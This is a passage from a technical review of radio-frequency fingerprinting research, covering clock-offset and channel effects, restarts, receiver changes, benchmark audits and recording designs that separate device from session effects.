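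where $r^*$ is again the signal with the sign of Q reversed. The unknown signal contributes only a positive factor, so every such product has the same angle, $2\pi\theta L$. The receiver adds up the products to average out noise, divides the angle of the sum by $2\pi L$ to get $\theta$, and turns the samples back accordingly.

An angle does not show how many full turns the signal has made, so each part of the preamble can measure offsets only up to a limit. The first part repeats every 0.8 microseconds and can measure offsets of up to 625 kHz in either direction. The second part repeats every 3.2 microseconds and gives a finer estimate, but it is ambiguous beyond about 156 kHz. An offset of 40 ppm at 5.8 GHz is 232 kHz, so Cekic and colleagues made a coarse correction with the first part and refined it with the second. Accuracy on the new day rose from 9.7% to 96.4%.

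Compensation discards whatever genuine evidence the offset contains. The team notes that a receiver that frequently picks up a device's signals could track the device's slow drift separately and treat a sudden jump as suspicious. This would catch simple attacks, but not an attacker who imitates the offset.

### Training with many offsets

Compensation requires a known protocol and a good estimate of the nuisance parameter, while augmentation requires only a model of how that parameter affects the signal. To augment the data, the engineer makes extra copies of each training packet with random offsets, so that the offset no longer identifies the device.

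The choice of offsets matters a great deal. In a preliminary experiment, the team left the original training packets clean and added offsets only to the test packets, then tried two ways of augmenting the training data:

| Offsets added in training | Test packets with no offset | Test packets at −20 or +20 ppm | Test packets anywhere from −20 to +20 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
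| Only −20 or +20 ppm | 3.3% | 99.3% | 13.5% |
| Anywhere from −20 to +20 ppm | 96.2% | 90.8% | 95.4% |

A network trained on the two most extreme offsets did not generalize to the milder offsets in between, or even to signals with no offset. It learned to handle only the offsets in its training data, so the training copies have to cover the whole range.

Adding the same set of offsets to every device's packets worked best for training on one emulated day and testing on another. The team calls this "orthogonal" augmentation. If each packet gets its own random offset instead, the added offsets can differ by chance between devices, and the network can learn those differences too. With 20 copies of each training packet, accuracy on the new day was 82.4% with shared offsets and 72.8% with separate ones.

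In the two-feature example, ideal augmentation would show each device equally often with $c$ near +1 and near −1. The channel term would then vanish from the log-odds, leaving $20s$, and the best classifier would be right 84% of the time on any day. Real augmentation falls short of this because the added offset comes on top of the device's own. If the added offsets range from −40 to +40 ppm, a device that starts at +30 ppm ends up between −10 and +70 ppm, and one that starts at −30 ppm ends up between −70 and +10 ppm. A total offset of +50 ppm therefore still rules out the second device.

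The team also augmented the test packets. It made $K$ copies of each, added a different random offset $\theta_k$ to each copy, and averaged the network's softmax outputs:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\left(y \mid f_{\theta_k}(x)\right)$$

Averaging reduces the effect of any single offset that the network happens to handle badly. With 100 copies, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 87.1%. The paper's summary gives 91.5% for what appears to be the same method, so both figures are best treated as approximate. Averaging did not help a network trained without augmentation, which stayed below 10%, because it had learned little about the hardware.

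Another method combines estimation with augmentation. It reconstructs the ideal preamble, including the estimated offset, subtracts it from the recording, and trains the network on augmented versions of the remainder. This method reached 93.2%, between the results for augmentation alone and for compensation.

### Echoes and the nulls they leave

For echoes, unlike clock offset, augmentation worked better than correcting the signal. The counterpart of compensation here is equalisation, in which the receiver estimates the channel from the known preamble and divides the signal by that estimate at each frequency. Even with 20 emulated training days, equalisation was 26.5 percentage points less accurate than augmentation. The team thinks the distortion left after equalisation is large enough to mask the fingerprint.

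The sizes involved make this plausible. If the estimated channel at some frequency is $H(1+\epsilon)$ instead of the true $H$, dividing the received signal by it leaves an error of roughly $\epsilon$ times the signal. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, a single measurement has an error of about 10% of the signal's amplitude. The mirror image in the ORACLE measurements was 17 to 18 decibels below the signal, or only 13 to 14% of its amplitude. Equalisation can also remove part of the fingerprint, because a receiver cannot separate the transmitter's filtering from filtering that happens in the air.

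Augmentation with random channels works better, but much less well than it did with offsets. After training on one emulated day, it reached only 47.8% on another. The reason is easiest to see in terms of frequencies. If device $i$ sends a signal with spectrum $X_i(f)$ through channel $H_i(f)$, and the engineer then applies a random channel $G(f)$, the network receives

$$\tilde{Y}_i(f) = G(f)\,H_i(f)\,X_i(f)$$

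At some frequencies, called nulls, the echoes cancel each other out and $H_i(f)$ is zero. For example, if two equally strong copies of a signal arrive 100 nanoseconds apart and in phase at the centre of the band, they cancel at 5 MHz on either side of the centre. Multiplying zero by any $G$ still gives zero, so all augmented copies from that device will lack the same frequencies, and the network can learn the gaps as the device's signature. Real channels more often have deep dips than exact zeros, but a random $G$ will rarely be large enough at those frequencies to fill them.

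Adding another channel cannot restore a missing frequency, but offsets add up, so adding a suitable offset can turn any offset into any other.

Recording on more days does help, because each device then has several different sets of nulls and none of them is a permanent signature. The team kept the number of training packets constant and spread them over more emulated days:

| Emulated training days | Accuracy on a new day, with augmentation |
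|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 71.8% |
| 3 | 79.7% |
| 10 | 97.7% |

All four figures include averaging over 100 test copies, which helps more here than it did for offsets. With two training days, averaging raised accuracy from 56.2% to 71.8%.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a general account of why variety helps. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. This description consists of the rule and the corrections for the rule's errors, and the corrections take up more space as the number of examples grows. A simple shortcut takes little space to describe, so it gives the shortest total description when data are scarce or the shortcut rarely fails. More varied training conditions make the shortcut fail more often, so fewer examples are needed before a more complex but more reliable rule gives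 a shorter total. In tests with coloured and marked digits, the amounts of data at which the theory predicted that networks would switch rules correlated closely with the amounts at which they did (0.976).

The theory also implies that more data can make shortcut learning worse. If a network can recognise the conditions under which an example was recorded, it may eventually benefit from learning a separate shortcut for each set of conditions. Marty and colleagues observed this. As the amount of data increased, their networks first relied more on the shape of the digit, then switched to a complicated set of marks that depended on the conditions.

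### Offsets and echoes together

A similar process may explain the results when Cekic and colleagues varied offsets and echoes together. Without augmentation or compensation, even training on 20 emulated days gave only about 5% accuracy on a new day. Nineteen devices on 20 days give 380 combinations of device and day, and the network could apparently learn these one by one instead of finding what each device's packets had in common.

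The table gives accuracy on a new day for the three best methods:

| Method | 2 training days | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensate the offset, augment the channel | 34.0% | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Augment both | 24.9% | 49.4% | 77.8% | 90.1% |
| Subtract the reconstructed preamble, then augment | 19.1% | 26.2% | 67.5% | 79.0% |

Compensating for the offset clearly helped with up to ten training days. With 20 days, the gap between the top two methods was too small to show which was better. In a related experiment with 20 days, accuracy ranged from 86.0% to 96.6% across five splits of the data. Equalisation again did badly, reaching only about 10% even when the team combined it with a remedy for the offset.

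The accuracies in the table may overstate performance on real new days. The emulation changed only the offset and the echoes, so any other peculiarity of the original recordings was the same in training and testing, and the network could have used it. Because the original recordings were not public, the team also simulated 19 devices that differed only in their I/Q imbalance and amplifiers, which removed any such peculiarities. Compensating the offset and augmenting the channel gave 91.8% accuracy on a new day when the training data covered 20 days, but only 11.3% when they covered one. Networks can therefore learn hardware flaws of this kind when the training data are varied enough.

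## New days, other receivers and restarted radios

When researchers emulate a new day, they change only the conditions they choose. On a real second day, the furniture may have moved, the room may be warmer, and someone has probably switched the radios off and on again. Any of these changes could lower a network's accuracy. To find out which one does, researchers have to keep the others fixed, for example by connecting the transmitter to the receiver with a cable so that moved furniture doesn't affect the signal.

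### Twenty radios on ten days

In *Exposing the Fingerprint*, Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues (2020) recorded 20 software-defined radios on several days. The radios were of two models but had the same plug-in radio board. They all sent the same WiFi frame repeatedly, so the message could not identify the sender, unlike in the aircraft recordings. In the main test room, a shared clock synchronized the radios' frequencies, which should have removed most differences in clock offset.

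WiFi spreads its data over many narrow, adjacent carriers. The receiver separates them with a Fourier transform and then equalises the signal. The team saved samples before the transform, after it, and after equalisation, and trained networks on each kind.

In the first setup, every radio had its own antenna on the ceiling. The team trained a network on each of ten days and tested it on all ten, giving 100 combinations of training and test day. The networks were close to 100% accurate on their training day and 5% accurate on any other day, no better than guessing among 20 radios. Ten combinations at 100% and ninety at 5% would average 14.5%, and the paper reports averages of 14.5% for equalised samples and 14.8% for samples taken just after the transform.

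For samples taken before the transform, the average was only 5%, so those networks must have done no better than chance even on data from the day they were trained on. The team attributes this to a lack of useful information in the samples. But a Fourier transform is reversible and cannot add information, so the networks more likely failed to extract what was there.

Al-Shawabka and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned only the channel. This is plausible, because each radio's antenna hung in a different place, which gave it a distinctive set of echoes. To remove that difference, the team connected the radios one at a time to a single antenna, and in another setup to a single cable. When they trained on one day and tested on another, accuracy on equalised samples fell from 83.45% to 8.72% with the shared antenna and from 87.41% to 29.68% with the cable.

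The team took the better result over the cable as a sign that a network learns more about the hardware when all radios have the same channel. But accuracy still fell by 58 percentage points, and a cable has no echoes off the walls and no people walking past. Something other than the surroundings must have changed between the two days. (The paper also shows cross-day results for an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio waves. The team recorded there on only one day, however, so it is unclear what those results mean.)

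Equalisation made no difference to accuracy across days in the setup with separate antennas, but it did help in a much larger collection of commercial WiFi devices supplied by DARPA, the US defence research agency. When tested on a new day with 50 of these devices, two networks trained on unprocessed samples were right 1.3% and 1.7% of the time, about what guessing would give. With equalised samples, they were right 17.5% and 23.2% of the time.

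The team's explanation is that the DARPA devices had different chips, so there were larger hardware differences for equalisation to bring out. A shortcut may also explain the result. If the devices kept their own network addresses, equalisation would have made those addresses easier to read too.

According to the abstract, accuracy on the DARPA data with equalisation fell from 30% to 17% on a new day, but the first figure comes from 100 devices and the second from 50. Telling 50 devices apart is easier, so the real drop was probably larger. The other network's accuracy appeared to rise on the new day, from 21.0% to 23.2%.

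### What a restart changes

A team that records on two days often restarts its radios in between, so the effect of the restart can look like an effect of time. In *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023) separated the two effects. They used seven software-defined radios of one model, one as the receiver and six as transmitters, and connected them by cable. The receiver's software removed leftover frequency and phase offsets before saving the samples, so clock drift should have had little effect.

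The team made two sets of cabled recordings:

- 78 recordings of five minutes each, in 13 rounds spread over three days. Each round covered all six transmitters, and the team restarted both the transmitter and the receiver after every recording.
- Six recordings of three days each, one per transmitter, with no interruption.

With the first set, the team trained a network on some of the rounds and tested it on another. Average accuracy was between about 30% and 60%, compared with 17% for guessing, and adding more training rounds did not help. When the network trained on 12 of the 13 rounds, the training data always included a neighbouring round from the same day as the test round, so having training data from close in time was not enough to make the network accurate.

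With the second set, they cut each recording into ten chunks, trained the network on one to nine of them and tested it on another. It misclassified about 1% of the samples, even though two chunks could be more than two days apart. Over a cable, a restart therefore reduced accuracy much more than the passage of time alone.

AlHazbi and colleagues define a restart, or "power cycle", as switching the radio off and on so that its software initialises again. These radios do much of their signal processing on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that the computer configures by loading a file into it. The FPGA changes the sampling rate and shifts the signal in frequency, a converter turns the digital signal into a voltage, and a separate module transmits it. The team's "likely" explanation is that a restart changes internal parameters in these components. They also calibrated the radios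 before each recording, and slight differences between calibrations could have the same effect.

Later work from the same group narrowed down the cause. Irfan, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2025), in *Shifting Signatures*, found that the fingerprint also changes when a radio reloads its firmware. *On the Reliability of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (2024) describes such a change every time the radio loads a new FPGA image, which happens whenever it starts a new communication. If so, many experimenters will have changed the fingerprint between recordings without turning the radio off.

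### Did the fingerprint change, or did the network learn the session?

These results could mean that restarting a transmitter replaces its fingerprint with a new one, or that part of the fingerprint survives but the network relies on something else that stays constant within a session.

The long recordings cannot settle this, because each transmitter had only one. Everything that was constant during those three days went with the label, including the state in which the receiver had started. A network that recognised the session would have scored just as well as one that recognised the radio. (The long recordings also had a lower sampling rate than the short ones, so the two sets differed in more than the restarts.)

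A second experiment on the short recordings suggests that part of the fingerprint survives. The team turned each block of 100,000 samples into an image showing how often the samples fell in each part of the I/Q plane, and trained a network on these images. After training on five rounds, this network was more than 90% accurate on a new round, compared with about 35% for the network trained directly on the samples. The transmitters must therefore have kept some recognisable traits through the restarts, which the network trained on samples failed to use. Averaging over so many samples also reduces noise, which probably explains some of the improvement.

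It is also unclear which radio's restart matters, since the team always restarted both. A recording contains only the sum of the transmitter's and the receiver's I/Q imbalance. If a restart changes the receiver's share by about as much as the transmitters differ from one another, every recording has a new total, even if no transmitter has changed. If the training data contain only one round, each transmitter appears with only one receiver state, and the network can learn that state as part of the transmitter's identity.

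AlHazbi and colleagues left restarting the two radios separately to future work. In *Beyond Static Signatures*, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2026) have since studied FPGA reloads in radios used as transmitters and as receivers.

In a wireless test in a house, the transmitter was in the living room and the receiver in the kitchen, with people crossing the path and restarts between recordings. The network trained on samples averaged about 45% accuracy, but its results varied widely with the choice of training and test rounds and sometimes exceeded 80%. A team that recorded only twice could therefore have reported a misleadingly high accuracy in good faith. The network trained on images again did better, and its average rose from about 60% to 85% as the training data covered more rounds.

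### How much of the loss is due to the channel?

Al-Shawabka and colleagues attribute the loss between days to the channel, while AlHazbi and colleagues call restarts the main cause. The 2020 results partly support the restart explanation. Accuracy fell by 75 points with a shared antenna and by 58 points over a cable, so most of the loss also occurred without a wireless channel. Subtracting one loss from the other doesn't isolate the channel's effect, though, because accuracy can hardly fall below 5% however many things change. AlHazbi and colleagues also note that the 2020 paper gives no details about restarts, so nobody can confirm that they caused its loss over the cable.

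Commercial devices provide better evidence of the channel's role. In *WiSig*, Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2021) published a dataset of 10 million packets from 174 off-the-shelf WiFi transmitters, which they recorded with 41 software-defined receivers on four days in March 2021. The equipment hangs in a grid from the ceiling of a large room. All transmitters used the same network address, and the team kept only the first 256 samples of each packet, which lie within the preamble.

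Hanna and colleagues compared the channel between one transmitter and one receiver on two days a week apart. It had clearly changed, although both radios were in the same places. They then trained networks to recognise six transmitters through one receiver. Accuracy was above 99% on the training day and dropped on a day a few weeks later. Equalising the samples left only a small drop. Equalisation removes echoes but is unlikely to undo most effects of a restart, so the channel seems to have caused more of the loss in this experiment than the state of the hardware did.

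Two details weaken that conclusion. After equalising each packet, the team restored its frequency offset, and a crystal that ran at nearly the same rate on both days could have helped the network recognise its transmitter. The same-day training and test samples also came from a single half-second recording, so the 99% was very easy to reach.

The disagreement may come partly from differences in equipment. Every transmitter in the restart experiments was a software-defined radio, which reloads much of its signal processing when it restarts. AlHazbi and colleagues tested only one radio model and say that they cannot infer the effect on other devices. A mass-produced WiFi chip's state may change much less between restarts. For software-defined radios, the cabled recordings make it hard to attribute the whole loss to the channel, but for commercial devices in an ordinary room, the channel still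 looks like the larger problem.

Fingerprinting research often uses software-defined radios. A study that uses them as transmitters may overstate how much a restart affects commercial devices. If the receiver is a software-defined radio, restarting it may affect the results whatever the transmitters are.

### Changing the receiver

WiSig also lets researchers change the receiver without changing the transmitter. Each transmitter sent packets to an ordinary WiFi access point while all the receivers listened, so the receivers' recordings come from the same transmission session.

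Hanna and colleagues used equalised samples recorded from ten transmitters on a single day. A network trained on recordings from one receiver was 99% accurate on new packets captured by that receiver, but less than 33% accurate on packets captured by five other receivers, where guessing would give 10%. Training on more receivers raised accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but the improvement levelled off at about 20 receivers. Accuracy on the training receivers fell slightly as their number grew, though it stayed above 95%.

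The receiver's own circuits are one obvious cause. Its clock may be another, because the equalised samples still contained the frequency offset. For example, suppose transmitter A has an offset of +2 parts per million at the first receiver, and transmitter B has +5. If the second receiver's clock runs 3 parts per million slower, A appears at +5 and B at +8. A network that relied on the offset would mistake A for B. The receivers also stood in different places, so they picked up different echoes, which equalisation probably did not remove completely. The experiment therefore measures the effect of moving a network to a new receiver, but does not show which property of the receiver is responsible.

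Training on many receivers and days has a cost as well. Hanna and colleagues trained networks on unequalised data from all four days and many receivers, with only 50 packets for each combination of transmitter, receiver and day. Accuracy was around 80% for ten transmitters and about 53% for 150, even though the test packets came from the same receivers and days. (WiSig has since become a standard benchmark, and a 2026 audit asked how much of the information in it belongs to the device.)

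### Changing the frequency

Many devices change frequency as they transmit. WirelessHART, a protocol for industrial sensors, divides its radio band into 15 frequency channels and hops between them from one transmission to the next. (A frequency channel is a slice of the radio band, whereas "channel" elsewhere in this report refers to the echoes a signal picks up.) Oscillators, amplifiers and antennas behave differently at different frequencies, so a device's distortions may change with every hop.

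Gutierrez del Arroyo, Borghetti and Temple (2022), in *Considerations for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting across Multiple Frequency Channels*, tested how changing the channel affects device identification, using eight sensors from two manufacturers. The antenna was 18 inches from each device, and the receiver could record all 15 frequency channels at once. They removed the clock offset and used the preamble. The training and test data came from the same two weeks of recordings, so frequency was the main systematic difference between them.

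Their measure of performance is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. If all classes are equally common and the classifier chooses each equally often, the coefficient follows from the accuracy $a$ and the number of classes $K$:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{Ka - 1}{K - 1}$$

With eight devices, an MCC of 0.9 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, and 0.05 to about 17%.

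The team trained three neural networks and a simpler classifier with hand-designed features, each on one frequency channel at a time. Performance generally declined with distance from the training channel. In the worst case, the MCC fell from above 0.9 on the training channel to below 0.05 on a distant one. Classifiers trained in the middle of the band worked well on several neighbouring channels. Of the four types trained at the upper edge, two did reasonably well on one neighbouring channel and the other two on none.

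When the team spread the same number of training packets over four frequency channels instead of one, the average MCC of the weakest type of network rose from 0.657 to 0.957, close to the result of training on all 15 channels. The classifiers must have found traits that persist across the band, and the one with hand-designed features found them more reliably than the neural networks did. Gutierrez del Arroyo and colleagues caution that they could not separate the transmitter's changes with frequency from those of the receiver and the surroundings.

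Huso, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, found that networks trained on images of IQ samples also lose much of their accuracy when the training and test frequencies differ. In discussing privacy, they say that someone who obtains leaked fingerprints to track a device will have more trouble without knowing the frequency at which they were recorded.

The table compares the main experiments. Accuracies in different rows are not directly comparable because the experiments used different numbers of devices and kinds of input.

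| What changed | How the team isolated it | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, with a separate antenna for each radio | Same message and a shared clock (Al-Shawabka and colleagues) | Near 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Day, with one shared antenna | Same antenna position for every radio (Al-Shawabka and colleagues) | 83.45% | 8.72% | 5% |
| Day, with one shared cable | No transmission through the air (Al-Shawabka and colleagues) | 87.41% | 29.68% | 5% |
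| Restart of both radios | Cabled recordings with and without restarts (AlHazbi and colleagues) | About 99% | About 30–60% | 17% |
| Receiver | Same day and transmission session, equalised samples (Hanna and colleagues) | 99% | Below 33% | 10% |
| Frequency channel | Same recording period, clock offset removed (Gutierrez del Arroyo and colleagues) | MCC above 0.9 | MCC below 0.05 | MCC 0 |

### Measurements from 2026

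Recent results show that a classifier can still perform well on a new day. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) describes networks that recognise satellites by their signals. They were trained on the first seven days of recordings, then tested without further changes on 25 later dates. The best version, which preprocessed the signals, averaged 97.75% on the later dates, with a gap of 0.41 percentage points between its best and worst dates. The original network averaged 90.81%.

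The accuracy of all versions still changed noticeably after the training period, but far less than in the 2020 experiment. Training on a week of recordings instead of a single day probably helped. Using satellites probably helped too, because engineers rarely restart or move a transmitter once it is in orbit.

The original network lost less accuracy after the training period than the better versions did, mainly because it was less accurate to begin with. A small drop in accuracy between days is therefore not enough to show that a network is reliable.

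Moving the transmitter still reduces accuracy. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) compares several methods on devices recorded at three locations while their temperature changed. Every method lost accuracy when the test signals came from a different location than the training signals. A method designed to handle temperature lost much less than those that ignored it or tried to remove its effect. Researchers are also still studying what happens when the receiver changes. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) simulates an operator who trains a network with one receiver and then installs another with different gain and phase errors.

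## What the 2026 benchmark audit could attribute to the device

Han used three public datasets, including WiSig, to test whether accurate networks recognise individual units, hardware models or recording sessions. The study is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and Han finalised part of the method only after seeing results on WiSig.

### Identity in bits

Han measures information instead of accuracy. Uncertainty about which device sent a packet is its entropy, $H(D)$. For $N$ equally common devices it is $\log_2 N$ bits, so eight devices give 3 bits. The mutual information between the device $D$ and the recording $X$ is the average amount by which the recording reduces that uncertainty:

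$$I(D;X) = H(D) - H(D \mid X)$$

If a recording always narrows eight devices down to two equally likely ones, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits.

Each device belongs to one hardware family $G$, such as a chip generation. Because the device determines the family, the information splits exactly into two parts:

$$I(D;X) = I(G;X) + I(D;X \mid G)$$

The first part concerns the family, and the second distinguishes devices within a family. If eight equally common devices form two families of four and the recording identifies the device perfectly, the total is 3 bits, with 1 bit for the family and 2 bits for the device within it.

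A positive $I(G;X)$ does not show that the chip families leave different traces. Any grouping of the devices has positive information if the recordings identify the devices, even if they do so only through each device's place in the room. Suppose someone paints four of the eight devices red and the other four blue, at random. A recording that identifies the device also determines its colour, so the mutual information between colour and recording is also 1 bit.

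The true information in real recordings is unknown, so Han estimates a lower bound. A network predicts the family of test packets, and the estimate is

$$B = H(G) - \text{average of } \left(-\log_2 q\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct family. Mutual information is never negative, but $B$ can be, if the network is confidently wrong. Take two equally common families and a network that always puts 99% on one of them but is right only half the time. Its average penalty is 3.33 bits, so $B$ is −2.33.

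### The test

Han's test compares the real families with arbitrary ones, on devices that the network has never received in training:

1. Divide the devices into folds (ten for WiSig) without looking at their families.
2. For each fold, train a network on all the other devices to predict the family from 16 numerical features of each packet. Then test it on the devices in the fold.
3. Pool the predictions and compute $B$, using the entropy of the families within each fold, because the folds contain different mixtures.
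4. Reassign the family labels at random among the devices, with the same group sizes, and repeat the procedure with the same folds. Do this 999 times.
5. Count the random groupings that score at least as high as the real one. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is $(b+1)/1000$.

Holding out whole devices prevents the network from identifying a device's family just by recognising the individual device, which it could do if packets from that device appeared in both training and testing.

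The p-value is meaningful only if devices would be interchangeable without a family effect. If devices of one family also stood close together or were recorded in the same hour, the real grouping could score better than shuffled groupings for that reason.

### WiSig: a difference without a positive score

Han used 134 WiSig devices from four hardware generations, in groups of 66, 18, 16 and 34. The real grouping scored −0.004 bits, and 999 random groupings averaged −0.291. None of the random groupings reached the real score, so the p-value was 0.001, the lowest this test can give.

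A network that ignored the signal and only output the proportions of the families in each fold would have scored zero. Even with the real generations, the network's probabilities for unfamiliar devices were no better than those proportions. Devices of one generation seem to share something that random groups lack, but Han could not show a positive amount of information about it.

An earlier version of the analysis gave a positive amount, 13% of the family entropy. Han had used the entropy of the whole fleet instead of the entropy within folds, which credited the network with 0.226 bits that came from the uneven folds. Han had also mistakenly ensured that every real family appeared in both the training and test sets without doing the same for the random groupings. Correcting these errors weakened the claim, so we have little reason to suspect that Han adjusted the method to get a better result.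 Still, a p-value from a procedure revised on the same data deserves less trust than usual, and Han does not present it as confirmation.

The cause of the difference is also unknown. The generations occupy different parts of the ceiling grid where Hanna and colleagues recorded WiSig, so devices of the same generation may look alike because of their surroundings. When Han repeated the test without equalisation, the gap between real and random groupings shrank from 0.288 to 0.149 bits but did not disappear, so equalisation did not create it. This result is weak evidence about the gap's source, because equalisation removes part of the transmitter's own filtering along with the echoes, and the equalised set also lacks the packets whose preamble the software failed to detect.

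### The LoRa replication

Han repeated the comparison on LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio protocol for sensors, this time committing to the analysis before opening the recordings. The data cover 15 devices, five each of three models. The real grouping scored +0.391 bits, again higher than all 999 random groupings, which averaged −4.713 bits.

This agrees with an earlier result on the same 15 devices. In *Towards Scalable and Channel-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa* (2021), a network trained on 30 radios of a fourth model identified the 15 devices with 88.67% accuracy. When it was wrong, it almost always mistook a device for another of the same model.

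Han lists several defects in the replication:

- The size of the gap, 5.104 bits, means nothing. Three equally common families have an entropy of only 1.585 bits, so no recording could contain that much information about them. The random groupings scored so badly because the network was confidently wrong about them, as in the two-family example.
- The folds were lopsided. With only three devices in each, Han's figures imply that every fold had two devices of one model and one of another.
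- The two parts of the information should add up to the total, but they did not. The estimates were 1.325 bits for the model and 1.007 for the device within it, which is 0.296 short of the 2.628 estimated for the device directly.
- Nobody documented the order of recording. The devices are numbered model by model, and if the team recorded them in that order, a slow drift in the receiver would look like a difference between models.

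To check for drift, Han shifted the five-device blocks by one to four devices, so that each block still contained neighbours but mixed device models. All four shifted groupings scored within the range of random groupings. This makes simple drift less likely, although Han designed the check after seeing the result, and it only works if the device numbering matches the order of recording.

The replication therefore supports the direction of the WiSig result but not its size. In a benchmark that mixes device models, some of the accuracy may come from telling models apart, which is easier than telling apart two units of the same model and less useful for authentication.

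### 122 radios of the same model

Using a single device model removes that problem. In *SMoRFFI*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) published recordings of 123 M5Stack Core2 controllers, a small commercial WiFi device. A script made each controller in turn send packets to a single receiver 50 centimetres away until the receiver had collected 1,000 preambles from it.

Guo and colleagues computed features such as frequency offset and I/Q imbalance, and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It identified 82.18% of test frames, or 89.06% after the team smoothed the features with a Kalman filter, which estimates a slowly changing value from noisy measurements. If the team filtered each device's recording before splitting it into training and test frames, the smoothed test features also contain information from neighbouring training frames. The three measures of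 frequency offset accounted for 54% of total feature importance. Since a crystal's frequency depends on its temperature, some of this could reflect each controller's temperature when it was recorded.

Han analysed 122 of these radios, leaving out one whose preambles had a different length. Their entropy is 6.931 bits, and the estimated lower bound on device information was 3.338 bits, just under half. The network named the correct radio for 38.1% of test packets, about 46 times the rate for guessing. (It had at most 60 packets per device, far fewer than the random forest.)

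The 3.338 bits depend on a correction that Han chose late. The uncorrected estimate fell from +0.514 bits to −0.097 when Han put the omitted radio back in, because the network was overconfident. Dividing all class scores by 3.33 before the softmax made the confidence more realistic and the estimate stable. This correction cannot change which radio gets the highest score, so it doesn't affect the 38.1%.

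The radios, or their recordings, clearly differ. But Han's training and test packets came from the same recording of each radio, which is unavoidable with this dataset.

### Why one session per device is not enough

Suppose the average value of some feature in a recording is $a_d + b_s$, where $a_d$ comes from device $d$ and $b_s$ from session $s$. If each device is recorded in its own single session, the data give only the sum $a_d + b_d$ for each device, where $b_d$ is the effect of that device's session. Adding 5 to $a_d$ and subtracting 5 from $b_d$ does not change the sum. The same data could therefore come from identical devices recorded in different sessions, or from different devices recorded under identical session conditions.

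Each device $D$ in the dataset corresponds to exactly one session $S$, so $I(D;X) = I(S;X)$, and the 3.338 bits estimate session information as much as device information. More packets would make the estimate more precise, but neither more packets nor a better network could separate the device's contribution from the session's. That takes evidence from outside the dataset, such as measurements of how much one radio of this model changes between sessions.

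Statisticians know this problem from biology, where samples processed together form a batch. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) simulated gene measurements for two groups of patients that did not really differ. When each group had its own batch, the classifiers made no errors on held-out parts of the data but were wrong about half the time on independent data. When both groups were spread evenly over the batches, the error rates on held-out data were nearly unbiased. A standard correction could not fix the data in which each group had its own batch. It makes the batches' averages equal, so it would also have removed much of any real difference between the groups.

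The usual safeguard is to hold out whole recordings, which requires at least two per class. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) did this for two drone models with four recordings each. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 0.74 with shuffled segments and 0.46 with whole recordings held out, about what guessing would give. A third model had only one recording, so Shulman had to exclude it from this test.

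With so few recordings, a classifier can succeed on shuffled data without learning anything about drones. If $N$ recordings differ at random in $p$ features, the chance that a linear rule can sort them into two prescribed classes is

$$C(N,p) = 2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

This equals 1 whenever $N \le p$. Shulman's drone comparison has eight recordings and roughly 20 features, so some rule based only on the recordings' peculiarities will fit. In a simulation where the best possible accuracy on new recordings was about 65%, strong differences between recordings raised the shuffled score to 99.5% and lowered the score on held-out recordings to 51.5%.

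### A recording plan that could separate them

Four radios, A to D, are enough to show what a better plan looks like. An engineer records each of them once a day for four days and moves them between four positions:

| Day | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Each radio now has four sessions, covering every day and every position once. If the effects of radio, day and position are additive, subtracting the average of B's recordings from the average of A's cancels the day and position effects and leaves the difference between the radios, plus noise.

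With this plan, the engineer can test a network by training it on the first three days and evaluating it on the fourth, when each radio is in the one position it has not yet occupied. A network that learned positions would misidentify each radio as one of the other three and score 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The engineer should also restart the transmitter and receiver before each recording. Otherwise, a state that lasts from one day to the next could still serve as a label.

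Even this plan can't separate the effects of a radio's circuits from those of things that travel with it, such as its antenna or battery. To study families as well, the engineer would need several units of each model, spread over the days and positions in the same way.

WiSig partly meets this standard because an experimenter can hold out one of its four days, but each transmitter stayed in its own position on all of them.

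### What else a fingerprint has to prove

Zhang and colleagues argue in their August 2026 framework that high accuracy does not explain why a classifier succeeds. They want researchers to examine four properties before trusting a fingerprint as proof of identity.

The first is uniqueness, meaning that each device's hardware differs from every other's. Random manufacturing flaws do not guarantee this, because two devices can have nearly the same flaws by chance. For example, 122 radios form 7,381 pairs. If a receiver could distinguish 1,000 equally likely fingerprints, about seven pairs would share one. To keep the chance of any match below 1%, the receiver would need to distinguish about 740,000 fingerprints.

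Stability means that a device's fingerprint stays similar over time and across channels and receivers, and distinguishability means that the receiver can still tell devices apart. The same-model recordings provide some evidence of distinguishability within a session but none of stability, because each radio was recorded in only one session. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing how much each device's measurements vary under realistic changes with how far apart different devices' measurements are. They report no measurements of their own and set no thresholds, so their framework lists questions to answer about a system but doesn't define a passing result.

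The last property is unforgeability. An attacker can succeed by sending signals that the receiver repeatedly accepts as the victim's, without reproducing the victim's circuits. Zhang and colleagues therefore want separate tests for attackers who replay recordings, use a device of the same model, generate signals with a software-defined radio, or adapt to the receiver's responses. Han's datasets can't be used to test for any of these attackers because they contain only devices that send under their own labels.

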